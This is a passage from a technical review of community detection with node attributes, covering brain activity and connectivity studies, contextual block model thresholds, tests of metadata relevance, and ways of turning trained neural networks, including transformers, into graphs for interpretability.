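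The contribution also depends on the weight $\alpha$. The average community assignments of motor, visual and other regions at $\alpha$ = 0.01 did not correlate significantly with those at $\alpha$ = 20 (r = −0.10). The variance between the three systems was about 40 times as large at $\alpha$ = 20.

### Practice and speed of learning

The contribution fell as people practised. Murphy and colleagues grouped the scans into ten stages by amount of practice, standardised each person's contributions, and took the median across people at each stage. A straight line fitted to the ten medians sloped downwards (R² = 0.496, p = 0.028). Seven stages involved 500 trials or fewer, and the others 740, 1,430 and 2,120, so the slope depends heavily on a few points. The medians also don't show how much people differed.

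People with a lower average contribution learned faster (R² = 0.197, p = 0.049). The correlation is about −0.44, but with a sample of 20, the data are compatible with anything from a strong correlation of around −0.74 to almost none.

A further analysis used each person's learning rate at each stage and again linked lower contribution to faster learning (p = 0.007). The model's R² was 0.44, but it was 0.47 when Murphy and colleagues used contributions from shuffled attributes instead. Most of the fit must therefore have come from the model's other terms, which allowed for differences between people and between stages.

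All three results point in the same direction, and none of the three relations was significant with shuffled attributes. This is somewhat reassuring, but finding one result significant and another non-significant does not establish that the two differ. A better test would shuffle the attributes many times and count how often a slope as steep as the real one appears.

Murphy and colleagues write that autonomy between activity and connectivity "is conducive to better learning". Their data cannot support a causal claim, because they observed differences between people without changing anyone's connectivity. Faster learners may have been more attentive or moved their heads less in the scanner, and either could affect the measured connectivity. The learning rate also describes how quickly someone improved, not how well they performed in the end.

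The study provides even less evidence about whether the communities are functional modules. It relates learning to the contribution, not to the communities themselves, and nobody tested whether the joint communities predict behaviour better than communities found from connectivity alone.

### Activity and connectivity as separate measurements

Murphy and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that activity and connectivity are complementary but not redundant. They support this by pointing out that how active two regions are does not determine their functional connectivity, which is true regardless of their statistical results. If one region's activity over three moments is 1, 2, 3 and another's is 10, 20, 30, the two are perfectly correlated, although the second is ten times as active. Two regions can also be equally active on average while one's activity rises whenever the other's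 falls.

This shows that the two measurements can differ, but not how much they differ in real brains. *Comparison of local activation, functional connectivity, and structural connectivity*, a study of working memory, supports Murphy and colleagues. Participants judged whether each item matched the one shown a certain number of steps earlier. When the task went from two steps to three, activation stayed in similar places except in the thalamus and the caudate, two structures deep in the brain, but the changes in functional connectivity depended on the difficulty.

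The relation between connectivity and function looks much closer when researchers use a region's whole pattern of connections. In *Connectivity and function are coupled across cognitive domains throughout the brain*, Hiersche, Saygin and Osher (2026) used average connectivity from 1,018 people at rest and activation maps for 33 mental functions, such as language and face perception. They divided the brain into regions and, within each one, modelled the activation at every point from that point's connectivity to the rest of the brain. The median fit was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Fits to randomly permuted data rarely exceeded about 0.5.

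These results do not contradict the weak match that Murphy and colleagues found. A region's activation may depend on exactly which regions it connects to, even if regions with similar activation are spread over both communities. Splitting a brain into two communities discards most of that detail, and so does adding up each region's edges. However, Hiersche and colleagues used group averages and took their activation maps from a tool that summarises published studies, so their fits describe a typical brain and don't show how closely connections and activation agree in one person.

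In *Neurobiological and behavioral relevance of intrinsic functional connectome constraints*, Tao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured 1,005 individuals. They predicted the activation of each of 400 brain regions by averaging the activation of all the others, weighted by their functional connectivity to that region at rest. They then correlated predicted with actual activation to score how closely each person's connectivity and activation agree. The average score was 0.59 for a language task, 0.45 for a motor task and 0.26 for a gambling task.

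People with higher scores tended to perform better. The correlation was 0.30 with accuracy for working memory and 0.14 with dexterity for the motor task. Several associations weakened after Tao and colleagues controlled for head motion, education and income, but some remained, including the one for working memory accuracy.

Better performance went with closer agreement between connectivity and activation, which appears to contradict what Murphy and colleagues reported, but the two results may be compatible. If the faster learners had a low contribution because their connectivity already followed the attribute, as in the top row of the table, then both studies found that agreement goes with better performance. Differences in what the studies measured could also explain the contrast. Tao and colleagues used connectivity at rest, the level of activation and performance on a single occasion,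 whereas Murphy and colleagues used connectivity during the task, the decline in activation and improvement over weeks. Tao and colleagues' finding is more secure because their sample was larger, but it does not establish what happens during learning.

Functional connectivity is computed from activity, so synapses, the physical contacts between biological neurons, are a closer counterpart to the weights of an artificial network. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) measured both activity and synapses in the visual cortex of one mouse (*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*). They recorded the cells' responses to videos and then traced the synapses with electron microscopy, obtaining the connections from 148 neurons to 4,811 others.

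Connected cells responded more similarly than cells whose branches came within five micrometres of each other without forming a synapse, so proximity alone cannot explain the result. The visual features a cell responded to helped predict its synapses, but the part of the visual field it responded to did not. Ding and colleagues found the same tendency in artificial recurrent networks trained on a simple classification task, where disrupting connections between similar neurons harmed performance more than disrupting random connections. They did not cluster either kind of network, so their work gives a reason to expect that joint clustering would find something, but does not show that it does.

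### Joint clustering with other attributes

Most other researchers who have clustered brain graphs with attributes used anatomy or location instead of activation. *Covariate-assisted spectral clustering* (2014) compares clustering by links alone, by attributes alone and by both together, a comparison missing from Murphy and colleagues' work. The method adds a weighted table of similarities between the nodes' attributes to a table of their links, then clusters the nodes using the main patterns in the combined table. The data were 42 brain graphs from 21 people, with between 707,000 and 935,000 nodes per graph. Each node was a tiny cube of brain tissue, and a link's strength was the estimated number of nerve fibres passing through the two cubes it joined.

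With location as the attribute, the method produced more compact and evenly sized clusters. The paper compares each set of clusters with a standard atlas of 70 brain regions using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement. Location alone matched the atlas best, scoring 0.226, followed by the combination at 0.169 and links alone at 0.082, so adding the links to location made the match worse. The combined clusters also resembled those from location alone (0.278) more than those from links alone (0.095).

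An atlas of compact regions favours clustering by location, so this does not prove that the links were useless, but it does show why beating the links-only result is not enough. The paper also reports a score of 0.838 with the atlas labels as the attribute, but in that case the algorithm received as input the same labels it was scored against.

*Robust Community Detection for Noisy Networks with Covariates* applies a newer model to 391 people, of whom 188 were healthy, 150 had mild cognitive impairment and 53 had dementia. The edges were functional connections among 68 brain regions, and the attributes were each region's volume, surface area and thickness. Agreement between the communities the model found and seven standard functional networks was 0.340 for the healthy group, 0.209 for those with mild impairment and 0.150 for those with dementia.

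The decline fits what doctors know about Alzheimer's, and the entorhinal cortex, which degenerates early in the disease, changed community from stage to stage. But the dementia group was also by far the smallest, and smaller samples give noisier communities. The standard networks came from healthy young adults, so some loss of agreement would be unsurprising in any group of patients. The paper compares its method with links-only and attributes-only clustering on simulated data but not on these brains, so it is unclear how much the anatomical measurements added.

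Attributes can also help by accounting for structure that the analyst already knows. *On spectral algorithms for community detection in stochastic blockmodel graphs* (2020) uses 114 brain graphs in which every node has two labels, one for left or right hemisphere and one for grey or white matter. Both labels affect which nodes connect. Giving the algorithm either label as an attribute helped it recover the other more accurately in most of the graphs. The gain came from separating the two labels' effects on the connections, and did not require members of a group to share an attribute.

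## When attributes help to find groups and when they mislead

Attributes can reveal groups that the edges are too weak to show, but they can also lead an algorithm to groups unrelated to the edges. For one idealised model, mathematicians have proved exactly how strong the edges and attributes must be to reveal the groups. In real networks nobody knows the true groups, so an analyst has to test how the attributes relate to the edges.

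### The limit for edges alone

A network can have real communities that no algorithm can find. One example is a very large network of two equal groups in which each node has 16 links on average, 9 to its own group and 7 to the other. The communities are real because nodes link more readily within a group than between groups. But the difference between a node's inside and outside links varies by chance by about √16 = 4, which is larger than the average difference of 2. No algorithm can do better than guessing unless the average difference exceeds 4, so nodes need on average more than 10 links inside their group and fewer than 6 outside.

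Fortunato and Hric describe the same problem in a standard benchmark of 128 nodes in four groups, again with 16 links per node. The groups are genuine communities as long as fewer than 12 of those links lead outside. The theoretical limit is 9, however, and three popular algorithms did no better than random assignment well before 12. (With so few nodes, the change is gradual.)

This limit applies only to sparse networks, where the average number of links per node stays fixed as the network grows. In a large enough dense network, any difference between the two edge probabilities is enough to find the groups. Groups of unequal size can also be easier to find, because a node's number of links may indicate which group it belongs to.

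### Combining two weak signals

Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, worked out how attributes change the limit. Their model has $n$ nodes in two equal groups, and each node has $p$ attributes. Node $i$ has $v_i = 1$ if it belongs to one group and $v_i = -1$ if it belongs to the other. The edges and attributes follow

$$\Pr(A_{ij} = 1) = \frac{d + \lambda\sqrt{d}\, v_i v_j}{n}, \qquad x_i = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{n}}\; v_i\, u + \text{noise}$$

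Here $d$ is the average number of links per node, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal in the edges. It equals the average difference between a node's inside and outside links, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so the limit for edges alone is $\lambda = 1$. The vector $u$ contains one random number per attribute and sets the direction in which the groups differ. The noise has variance 1 for every attribute, and $\mu$ is the strength of the signal in the attributes. Finally, $\gamma = n/p$ is the number of nodes per attribute. (These letters are standard for this model. The $\mu$ and $\gamma$ here are unrelated to the means and priors in the earlier formulas.)

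From the attributes alone, an algorithm can beat guessing only if $\mu^2/\gamma > 1$. With both sources, the condition is

$$\lambda^2 + \frac{\mu^2}{\gamma} > 1$$

Suppose a network has 1,000 nodes and 1,000 attributes, so $\gamma = 1$. Each node has on average 9.6 links inside its group and 6.4 outside it, which gives $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\lambda^2 = 0.64$. If $\mu$ is about 0.71, the attributes contribute 0.50, even though the groups typically differ by just 0.05 standard deviations on any one attribute. Links and attributes are each below the threshold of 1, but their total is 1.14, so an algorithm that uses both can find the groups. If the attributes contributed only 0.30, the total would be 0.94 and no algorithm could find them.

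Passing the threshold guarantees only that an algorithm can beat guessing by some fixed margin, however large the network becomes. If a network barely passes, the algorithm may still put many nodes in the wrong group.

Deshpande and colleagues derived the threshold with a non-rigorous method from physics and proved it for networks with many edges per node. Lu and Sen (2020), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Model*, proved it for any average degree above 1. Their algorithm follows paths that mix steps along edges with steps through the attributes, in the ratio $\lambda^2$ to $\mu^2/\gamma$, so in the example 56% of the steps would use edges and 44% attributes. Paths that used edges alone would carry only noise. The right balance therefore depends on how informative each source is, whereas Murphy and colleagues scaled their attribute term by the number of nodes.

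*Fundamental Limits of Community Detection in Contextual Multi-Layer Stochastic Block Models* (February 2026) extends the analysis to several sparse, noisy networks with attributes.

### What the threshold assumes

The proof requires the number of attributes to grow in proportion to the number of nodes, so it does not apply directly to a single statistic such as each neuron's mean activation. If two equal groups have a single normally distributed attribute, with means one standard deviation apart, an analyst who knows those means can classify 69% of the nodes correctly without using any edges. Recording each neuron's activation on thousands of inputs would be closer to the theorem's setting.

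The model's sparse edges also match neural networks poorly, because in most trained networks nearly every possible weight between neighbouring layers is nonzero. Deshpande and colleagues also studied a version in which every pair of nodes has an edge with a noisy strength, and proved the same threshold for it. With 1,000 nodes and no attributes, the average strengths within and between groups would have to differ by about 0.06 standard deviations for the groups to be detectable.

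The model also treats edges and attributes as independent once the groups are known, which is doubtful when the attributes are activations, because the network computes them from its weights. Its most important assumption is that edges and attributes reflect the same two groups. Simulations often make the same kind of assumption. *Robust Community Detection for Noisy Networks with Covariates* reports that its method was the most accurate of those compared on artificial networks of 200 nodes in eight communities. The attributes could be strong or weak, but they always came from the true communities.

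### Why attributes are not the right answers

Researchers have often scored community detection algorithms by how well the communities they find match a known attribute. Peel and colleagues object that a poor match has at least four possible explanations: the attribute may be irrelevant to the edges, the attribute and the communities may reflect different aspects of the network, the network may have no detectable communities, or the algorithm may have failed, which is what most researchers assumed.

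The karate club network shows how judging a method by a single attribute can mislead. The ordinary SBM tends to divide the club into leaders and followers, while the degree-corrected SBM tends to divide it into the factions. A researcher who knew only the factions would conclude that degree correction works better, but one who knew only which members were club officers might conclude the opposite.

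Even accurate labels can reflect something other than social ties. One member of the karate club had more ties to the president's side but joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks away from his black belt exam and would have had to start again as a novice under the president. Algorithms that follow his friendships place him with the president's faction, which contradicts his label.

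Fortunato and Hric report that communities and attribute groups also agreed poorly in most of the large social, information and technological networks in one comparison. No algorithm did particularly well on any of them.

Peel and colleagues prove that edges cannot determine the true groups, because any network could have come from a single group whose members link at random, or from a process that puts every node in its own group and fixes each edge separately.

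They also prove that no algorithm is best for every task, but an algorithm can still do better on networks that fit its assumptions. Using an attribute adds the assumption that it reflects the same groups as the edges, which helps when this is true and can do harm when it is not.

The theorem measures accuracy with an adjusted form of mutual information because ordinary NMI favours finer divisions. For example, three nodes can be divided in five ways. An algorithm that ignores the edges and always leaves each node by itself has an average NMI of 0.66 across those five possible answers, while one that always puts all three together averages 0.20. Because of this bias, NMI comparisons between methods that return different numbers of communities also need caution.

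### Comparing real labels with shuffled ones

Peel and colleagues' blockmodel entropy significance test checks whether an attribute describes the edges better than chance. The analyst divides the nodes by their labels and, for each pair of labels $r$ and $s$, counts the possible edges $N_{rs}$ and the actual edges $m_{rs}$. The entropy is the number of bits needed to record the edges when the edge probability for each pair of labels is known:

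$$H = \sum_{r \le s} N_{rs}\, h\!\left(\frac{m_{rs}}{N_{rs}}\right), \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A pair of labels adds nothing to the total entropy if all or none of the possible edges between their nodes exist. The analyst then shuffles the labels among the nodes many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an entropy at least as low as that of the real labels.

In a network of two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle can be given its own label. Every pair within a triangle has an edge, so those pairs need no bits. Only one of the nine pairs between the triangles has an edge, and recording those nine pairs takes about 4.5 bits. There are ten ways to divide six nodes into two groups of three, and the other nine divisions each take about 14.4 bits. The p-value is therefore 0.1, even though the labels describe the edges almost perfectly. By contrast, in a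 network of thousands of nodes, a very weak relation can give a tiny p-value.

Peel and colleagues applied the test to 71 lawyers at one firm, using separate networks for friendship and for working on cases together:

| Attribute | Friendship | Working together |
|---|---|---|
| Partner or associate | below 0.000001 | below 0.001 |
| Office | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Type of practice | 0.033 | below 0.000001 |
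| Gender | 0.034 | 0.094 |
| Law school | 0.134 | 0.922 |

Several attributes describe the same network better than chance, so none of them can be its one true grouping. Peel and colleagues call all five attributes relevant, but law school was not significant in either of these networks or in a third, which records professional advice. The result also depends on the model. With three other versions of the SBM, the p-value for law school in the friendship network ranged from 0.014 to 0.167.

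For neurons, the analyst should shuffle labels only within each layer. Weights connect neighbouring layers, so an attribute that merely differs from layer to layer would otherwise pass the test easily.

*Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length* (Mangold and Roth, 2023) introduces a measure of how strongly an attribute relates to a network's group structure. Entropy tends to fall as the number of labels rises, so it is unsuitable for comparing an attribute that has two values with one that has twenty. Mangold and Roth add the bits needed to describe the model itself, which increase with the number of labels. They then compare the attribute's total with the total for the best division of the network and with totals for shuffled labels. An attribute whose total is close to the best one is strongly relevant, even if its groups differ greatly from those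 in the best division.

### Freeing nodes from their labels

An attribute can pass the shuffling test and still disagree with the communities an algorithm finds. Peel and colleagues' neoSBM helps to show whether the attribute is a rough version of those communities or a separate division. Each node is either fixed to its attribute label or free to join any community. If $f$ is the prior probability that a node is free and $k$ is the number of free nodes, the model maximises

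$$\log L_{\text{SBM}} + k \log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

At $f = 0.1$, the penalty for freeing a node is about 2.2, so the model frees it only if the fit to the edges improves by more than that. The penalty falls to zero as $f$ rises to 0.5, where the result becomes the ordinary SBM's best division.

The analyst raises $f$ gradually and tracks the model's fit. If the fit improves steadily, the model is correcting the attribute labels a few at a time. If the fit stays flat for a long stretch and then jumps, no small set of changes improved it enough to outweigh the penalty, but moving many nodes at once did. In that case, the attribute lies near a good division of the nodes that is separate from the best one.

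Both patterns appear in the karate club. The model starts from the factions and first moves a single member, reaching a locally best division. With degree correction, this is also the best division overall, so nothing more changes. Without degree correction, the model stays there until the penalty for moving members is low enough, then jumps to a division into leaders and followers.

A path without jumps is harder to interpret. In the lawyers' friendship network, the path from law school reached the best division without stopping at another good one, while the path from office stopped at one. Peel and colleagues conclude that law school is more closely associated with the network's overall structure. But in the shuffling test, office was strongly related to friendship and law school was not significantly related. Labels that have little to do with the edges can also produce a path without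 stops, because they have no good division of their own. It is therefore safer to run the shuffling test first and trace a path only for attributes that pass.

### Predicting the links of missing nodes

A more practical way to measure whether attributes help is to test whether they improve prediction. Hric, Peixoto and Fortunato (2016), in *Network structure, metadata and the prediction of missing nodes and annotations*, removed a few nodes from each of many real networks and fitted a joint model to the rest. They then calculated how probable the removed nodes' actual links were, with and without knowledge of their attributes. Their score is the probability with attributes divided by the sum of the two probabilities, so a score above 0.5 means the attributes helped.

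In a network of American college football teams, knowing a team's conference made it easier to predict its opponents. Researchers had long used conference labels from the wrong season, and correcting them improved the predictions further. Attributes improved predictions in most of the networks tested but made them worse in a minority.

To find out why, Hric and colleagues built artificial networks with three kinds of attributes. Attributes that followed the true groups improved predictions, and random attributes made almost no difference. The third kind, which formed clear groups that cut across the groups in the edges, made predictions worse.

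The joint model has to explain both the links and the attributes, so it splits every true group by attribute. Ten groups of 30 nodes can become up to 100 subgroups of about three nodes each. All members of a true group link in the same way, but three nodes are too few to estimate a linking pattern reliably, so the model fits chance differences between subgroups as if they were real. This problem disappeared when each true group had 1,000 nodes. The Gaussian model described earlier carries the same risk.

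Prediction can also help an analyst choose how much weight to give the attributes. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues used 1% of the votes cast by 441 members of the US House of Representatives to predict the other 99%. Predictions kept improving as party was given more weight, and improved sharply near a weight of 1. An intermediate weight worked best for home state. They conclude that joint modelling improves predictions only if the attributes are correlated with the links and the two sources contribute similar amounts to the likelihood. An analyst clustering neurons could likewise hide some edges and choose the weight that best predicts them, rather than the weight that maximises the likelihood.

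### Attributes that affect the edges directly

An attribute can be strongly related to the edges and still mislead. *Covariates-Adjusted Mixed-Membership Estimation* (2025) separates attributes that carry information about community membership from attributes that affect the edges directly. In a citation network whose communities are research topics, authors at the same institution may cite each other more often whatever they work on. If a model treats institution as a clue to topic, it could group authors by institution instead. Models that account for the direct effect of institution on citations, like Li's third design, are more likely to recover the topics.

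The shuffling test cannot make this distinction, since institution would pass it. The same problem could arise if an edge between two neurons is the share of inputs on which both are active. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on half the inputs will both be active on a quarter of them, but two that are each active on a tenth will both be active on only 1%. Mean activity would then predict the edges even if the neurons had no function in common.

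### When both groupings are real

A network's edges may reflect two real groupings at once. Mangold and Roth give the example of an online political discussion in which supporters of the same party interact more with each other, and experts form a well-connected core that spans both parties. Party and expertise should both pass the shuffling test, and a neoSBM path from the lower-scoring grouping may include a jump. An attribute is then useful for choosing which division to study, and Newman and Clauset recommend their method for this.

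Judging groupings is harder when only one of them is visible in the edges. In the four-neuron network, ablation showed that the grouping by input, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the grouping by sign, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, are both real divisions of labour. Suppose an analyst gives each input and output its own label and shuffles only the labels of the neurons. Describing the edges takes 0 bits with the grouping by input and 16 bits with the grouping by sign. No division of the neurons into pairs takes more than 16 bits, so the grouping by sign has a p-value of 1.

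A high p-value therefore means only that these edges do not reflect the grouping. Here the edges were the absolute values of the weights, which discard the signs that separate positive from negative numbers. Predicting hidden edges would miss the grouping for the same reason, and would favour ignoring activity entirely.

Joint clustering does not solve the problem either. If the number of communities is fixed at two, the weight given to the attributes determines which grouping the algorithm returns. If the number can grow, the algorithm may split the neurons by both groupings at once, which here leaves four communities of one neuron each and hides both divisions of labour. When the tests suggest that weights and activity describe different groups, the analyst should cluster each source separately and test both sets of groups by ablation, using tasks that suit each set.

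## Turning a trained network into a graph with attributes

An analyst can turn the same trained network into many graphs. An edge between two neurons may stand for a weight, a correlation or a shared effect on the output, and a neuron's attribute may be any summary of its activations. Some of these choices make the communities depend on features of the weights that don't affect what the network computes.

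### Edges from weights

The simplest edge is the weight itself. Filan and colleagues used its absolute value and left out the biases, the constants added to each neuron's sum. In a convolutional network, where a neuron is a whole channel, a small grid of weights connects two channels, so they added up the absolute values in the grid.

These edges are computed without data, so they show what one neuron could pass to another, not what it does pass. A large weight from a neuron that is always silent still counts as a strong edge. The edges also have no sign, so a weight of −5, which suppresses the next neuron, gives the same edge as a weight of 5, which excites it. The graph ignores direction too, but this loses little information because the analyst knows which layer comes first.

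In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) kept the signs of the weights by making one table of the weights at or above a threshold and another of those at or below minus the threshold. The tables don't record the size of each weight, so a weight just past the threshold counts as much as one ten times larger.

### Layers without internal edges

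Neurons in the same layer of an ordinary network don't connect to each other, so a graph of weights has no edges inside a layer. This is awkward for methods that look for dense groups. Filan and colleagues searched for a division with a low normalised cut. For each group, this measure divides the total strength of the edges leaving the group by the sum of its nodes' total edge strengths. A group within one layer scores 1, the worst possible value, because all its edges leave the group, so good groups have to span several layers.

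Clustering the whole network at once suits a network with parallel pathways, but two neurons in the same layer can end up together only because they share neighbours. Hod and colleagues did this and then split each cluster at the layer boundaries, because different depths tend to develop different representations. They also tried clustering one layer at a time, using its connections to the layers on either side.

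An SBM works better because members of a community only need to connect to the rest of the network in the same way. But it may just return the layers, which the analyst already knows. If every weight between neighbouring layers is nonzero, making each layer its own community perfectly predicts which edges exist. One solution is to exclude pairs of nodes that the architecture cannot connect from the likelihood, which still allows communities to span layers. Watanabe and colleagues instead fitted a separate model to each layer.

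### Edges from activity

Correlations can link any two neurons, including two in the same layer. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) uses similarities between the neurons of a hidden layer as edges, so methods that look for densely connected groups work again. In layers of 64 neurons, these methods rarely found more than six clusters.

*Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (Horta, Tiddi and colleagues, 2021) correlates every pair of neurons across an image classifier, including the output neurons, using Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so doesn't assume a straight-line relation. It keeps only correlations above 0.3, which removes all the negative ones. Hod and colleagues square the correlations, so strong negative correlations also become strong edges. They also use each neuron's sum before the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero,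 because the size of a negative sum may be informative.

These details can decide whether an edge exists. In the four-neuron network described earlier, neurons 1 and 2 together compute the absolute value of x. Before the ReLU, their sums are x and −x, which always have a correlation of −1, so squaring the correlation gives the strongest possible edge. After the ReLU, at most one of the two is active at a time. Their correlation is still negative, so a positive threshold on the unsquared correlation leaves them unconnected.

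Correlations also reflect patterns in the data. If x and y were equal in every input, neurons 1 and 3 would have a correlation of 1, though no path in the network connects them. The edge between them would disappear with different inputs.

Shilov and colleagues linked neurons that matter on the same prompts. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would alter the log probability of the predicted next word. For each prompt, they listed the five neurons in each layer with the largest absolute scores. They then counted the prompts for which both neurons in a pair were listed. The strength of the edge between the two neurons is the number of standard deviations by which this count exceeds the count expected by chance.

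Suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of 10 million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. A pair that shared 1,300 would be more than nine standard deviations above chance, which passes the threshold of eight that Shilov and colleagues used, even though 1,300 is only 30% more than expected. The score depends on both the strength of the relation and how certain it is, so a relation of the same strength scores higher with more prompts.

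These edges have the advantage of using each neuron's estimated effect on the output, but they miss neurons that do the same job on different inputs. Neurons 1 and 2 are never active together, so at least one of them has a score of zero on every input.

| Edge | Sign | Direction | Depends on inputs | Neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | Lost | Known from the layers | No | No edge, but shared neighbours |
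| Correlation of activations, positive only | Negative links dropped | None | Yes | No edge |
| Squared correlation before the ReLU | Lost | None | Yes | Strongest possible edge |
| Mattering on the same inputs | Lost | None | Yes | No edge |

Some researchers keep the signs of correlations. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) describes signed graphs of 4,096 units at 64 points in each language model, with the 20 strongest correlations per unit as edges. The paper compares the communities in these graphs with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a layer responds to a small change in each input. Unlike a correlation, the Jacobian distinguishes inputs from outputs, so it can show which communities influence which.

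### Edges in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need an extra step because no weights directly connect their MLP neurons. The neurons affect each other through the residual stream, a shared vector that every layer reads and adds to. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) explains that each neuron has input weights that read from this vector and output weights that write to it.

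The connection from an earlier neuron to a later one is therefore the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input vector. Suppose the stream has three numbers. If neuron A writes (1, 0, 2) and neuron B reads with weights (3, 5, −1), each unit of A's activation changes B's sum by 1×3 + 0×5 + 2×(−1) = 1. If neuron C reads with weights (0, 4, 0), A has no direct effect on it. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the term "virtual weights" for these products.

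Because the stream carries everything forward, virtual weights connect each layer to all later layers, not just the next one. Neurons in the same layer still have no edges between them, since they all read the stream before any of them writes to it.

Llama-3.1-8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Each neuron has two input vectors, a gate and an "up" vector, so the graph has about 204 billion virtual weights. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) mention size as one difficulty of neuron-level graphs, along with edges that have both signs and directions. They used whole components as nodes instead, such as an attention head or all the neurons of a layer.

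Virtual weights are also only approximate in most transformers. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, which rescales the values by an amount that depends on the input. Tan and colleagues point out that virtual weights therefore describe the connections only up to this rescaling. The factor is the same for every neuron reading at that point, so comparing edges into one layer is safer than comparing edges into different layers. Virtual weights also leave out indirect routes, such as those through attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

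A graph with one number per pair of nodes cannot capture how connections interact. Tan and colleagues show that the effect of changing two inputs to a component together may differ from the sum of the effects of changing each separately. This happens inside every Llama neuron, because the neuron multiplies a value computed with its gate vector by one computed with its up vector.

### Choosing the attributes

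Two neurons can look alike or different depending on how their activations are summarized. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on every input, and another has 10 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean absolute activation of 1, so this attribute, the closest to overall activity in a brain region, can't separate them. Variance and firing rate can, since the variances are 0 and 9 and the neurons fire on 100% and 10% of inputs. The difference matters because an analyst could replace the constant neuron with a bias in the next layer without changing the network's output.

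Firing frequency shows how specialised a neuron is, but not how strongly it responds. Measuring it also requires a definition of firing. In a ReLU network, we can count a neuron as firing whenever its activation is above zero, but activations in a Llama model can be negative.

Selectivity is the attribute most directly related to function, but the analyst must choose the categories in advance. It also makes testing harder, because if selectivity for faces helped to form a community, finding that the community responds to faces proves little. Ablation is still informative because selective neurons may not be necessary for a task, but the joint communities should have to outperform a simple list of the most selective neurons.

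In a convolutional network, each neuron produces a map of activations for each image, and the analyst has to reduce it to a single number. Horta and colleagues averaged the map, which loses information about where in the image the neuron responded. Hod and colleagues summed the absolute values of the activations before the ReLU, so a neuron with −5 everywhere, which the ReLU would set to zero, gets the same value as one with 5 everywhere.

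### The same function with different edges

Suppose a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight of 2, an outgoing weight of 2 and a mean activation of 3. If the incoming weight and the bias become ten times as large, so does the activation on every input, and the mean rises to 30. Dividing the outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change:

| | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Mean activation | Mean contribution to the next neuron |
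|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Rescaled | 20 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 |

The network still computes exactly the same function, but both edges and the attribute have changed. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that every hidden neuron can have its own positive factor. An analyst could therefore freely change 1,000 scales in a network with 1,000 hidden neurons.

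This rescaling can alter the communities. Half the neuron's total edge strength was on its input side before rescaling, but 99% is afterwards, so a method that looks for dense groups would tend to group the neuron with its inputs. With the opposite rescaling, multiplying the outgoing weight by 10 and dividing the incoming one by 10, the method would tend to group it with its outputs.

Rescaling can also create a false relation between edges and attributes. Neurons with large scaling factors have both strong incoming edges and high activations, so a joint model could group them even if they have nothing else in common.

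Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how badly such rescaling can affect a related task, choosing which neurons to keep when shrinking a network. One existing method keeps the neurons whose activations vary most. Asiaee rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100 without changing the function the network computed. The sets of neurons the method chose before and after rescaling shared only 35% of their combined neurons, close to the third expected by chance. The rescaling factors were extreme, so the result may not be typical.

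Llama-style neurons have a similar freedom. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying a neuron's up weights by a factor and dividing its output weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that the gate weights can't be rescaled this way, because the gate passes through a function whose output doesn't grow in proportion to its input. A virtual weight that ends at a gate therefore depends only on the writing neuron's scale, while one that ends at an up vector depends on the reading neuron's scale too.

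*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) allows the factor to be any nonzero number, including a negative one. A factor of −1 reverses the sign of a Llama neuron's activations, and of its correlations with other neurons, without affecting the output. For these neurons, keeping only positive correlations would make the graph depend on an arbitrary choice of sign, and counting positive activations would make the attribute depend on it too. Squared correlations avoid the problem because they stay the same when the sign changes.

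### Removing the arbitrary scale

Rescaling ReLU neurons leaves some measurements unchanged, such as firing frequency and correlations between neurons. The scores that Shilov and colleagues used also stay the same, because a tenfold increase in activation makes the gradient ten times smaller.

Multiplying mean activation by the norm of the outgoing weights, which measures their overall size, makes it usable. The product is 3 × 2 = 6 before rescaling and 30 × 0.2 = 6 afterwards. For variance, Asiaee multiplies by the squared norm, and this version chose identical sets of neurons in the rescaling test. These products describe how much a neuron contributes to the next layer, which is closer to its function than activation alone. They are still imperfect because the next layer may cancel or not use part of that contribution.

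The edges need the same treatment. One option is to normalise each neuron according to a fixed rule before building the graph. Several rules would make the two versions of the example neuron identical:

| Rule | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming norm is 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Incoming and outgoing norms are equal | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean activation is 1 | 0.67 | 6 | 1 |

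Each rule removes the arbitrary scale, but different rules produce different edges, so the communities may differ too. An analyst should check whether the communities stay the same under a different rule. The last rule also makes mean activation useless as an attribute, because every neuron then has the same value.

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation, a step that divides each neuron's sum by its standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma$. Filan et al. and Hod et al. both multiplied the incoming weights by $\gamma/\sigma$. If those weights grow tenfold, so does $\sigma$, and the edge stays the same. But the correction removes only part of the freedom to rescale weights without changing the network's output, because one can still multiply $\gamma$ and the constant added after it by 10 and divide the outgoing weights by 10.

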